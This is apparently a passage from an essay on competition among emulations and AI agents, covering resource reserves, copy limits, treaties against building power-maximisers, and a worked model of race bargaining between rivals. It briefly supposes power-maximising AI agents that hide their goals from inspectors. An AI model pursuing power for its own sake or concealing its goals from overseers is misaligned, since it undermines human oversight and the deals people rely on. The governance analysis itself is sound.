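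If one delivery in twenty went wrong and the victim lost the unsecured fifth, the traders would lose 1 per cent of the value of their trade. If that loss came out of their growth, it would equal the disadvantage that let friendless traders catch up in 1,390 generations. The arrangement can therefore survive strong competition only if goodwill makes up for the loss, or if rivals have to follow the same rule. The businessmen in Macaulay's study who left their contracts vague did seem to profit from goodwill. Leaving contracts incomplete would do little for fun, because fun doesn't involve a contract.

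### Reserving resources for friends and games

A society could set aside some resources for activities with no competitive use, much as countries keep national parks on land that developers could use more profitably. Emulated traders given free hardware in such a reserve could have dinner every night because they would have no rent to earn. The third premise would not hold inside the reserve, since nobody there would have to win anything to survive. The society would give up whatever else the resources could have produced, and it would also have to defend them.

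The reserve would also need a limit on copying. Bostrom points out that a program guaranteeing emulations an income would soon go bankrupt if they could reproduce freely. If the residents doubled every day, a reserve meant for a million would have to support a billion after ten days. Friends who wanted to live there would have to accept a limit on their number.

People might have to set aside resources for games early. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. It could then outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and would have little reason to give up any of that energy for games.

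### Agreements not to build power-maximisers

Carlsmith points out that nobody can make a deal with a power-maximiser, but before any exist, the most powerful countries and companies could agree with each other not to build them. This would block the third premise by keeping the most dangerous competitors out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a related proposed treaty, which would delay superintelligence until it can be developed safely. It also includes a plan for introducing the treaty in stages, though its authors do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

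Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why powerful rivals might want to make some deals early. Suppose the United States and China each have 10 units of resources, and the winner of a race for advanced AI will end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Each values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. A country with a chance p of winning would then value the race as much as a guaranteed 10,000^p units.

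| Country's chance of winning the race | Guaranteed amount it would find equally good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 631 |
| 90% | 3,981 |
| 95% | 6,310 |

An even split would give each country about 5,000, so both should accept it unless one is more than about 92 per cent sure of winning. They would therefore have to agree before the winner is obvious. In the same model, a power-maximiser makes a poor partner. If it valued every unit equally, it would narrowly prefer to race, because an even chance of winning would be worth 5,000.5 to it on average.

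The countries would also have to keep their promises without a higher authority to enforce them. Forethought suggests that they grow at the same pace, with each able to see what the other is doing and neither able to win by cheating once. AI systems might enforce the terms, even against the country that built them. To limit the damage from a bad deal, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* recommends capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, checking that the parties understand the terms, and providing ways to cancel deals that were clearly mistaken from the start.

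A ban on power-maximisers would be harder to check than a division of resources. An agent that wants growth for its own sake may behave exactly like one that is postponing enjoyment until the competition is over, so inspectors would have to examine its goals. They would also have to watch everyone capable of building a powerful mind, which would mean losing a good deal of privacy. If the agreement covered all of them and could never end, it would already be a singleton of the kind Bostrom described, a stable alliance with nobody outside it. An expiry date would make a permanent tyranny less likely, but the competition could start again when the agreement ran out.
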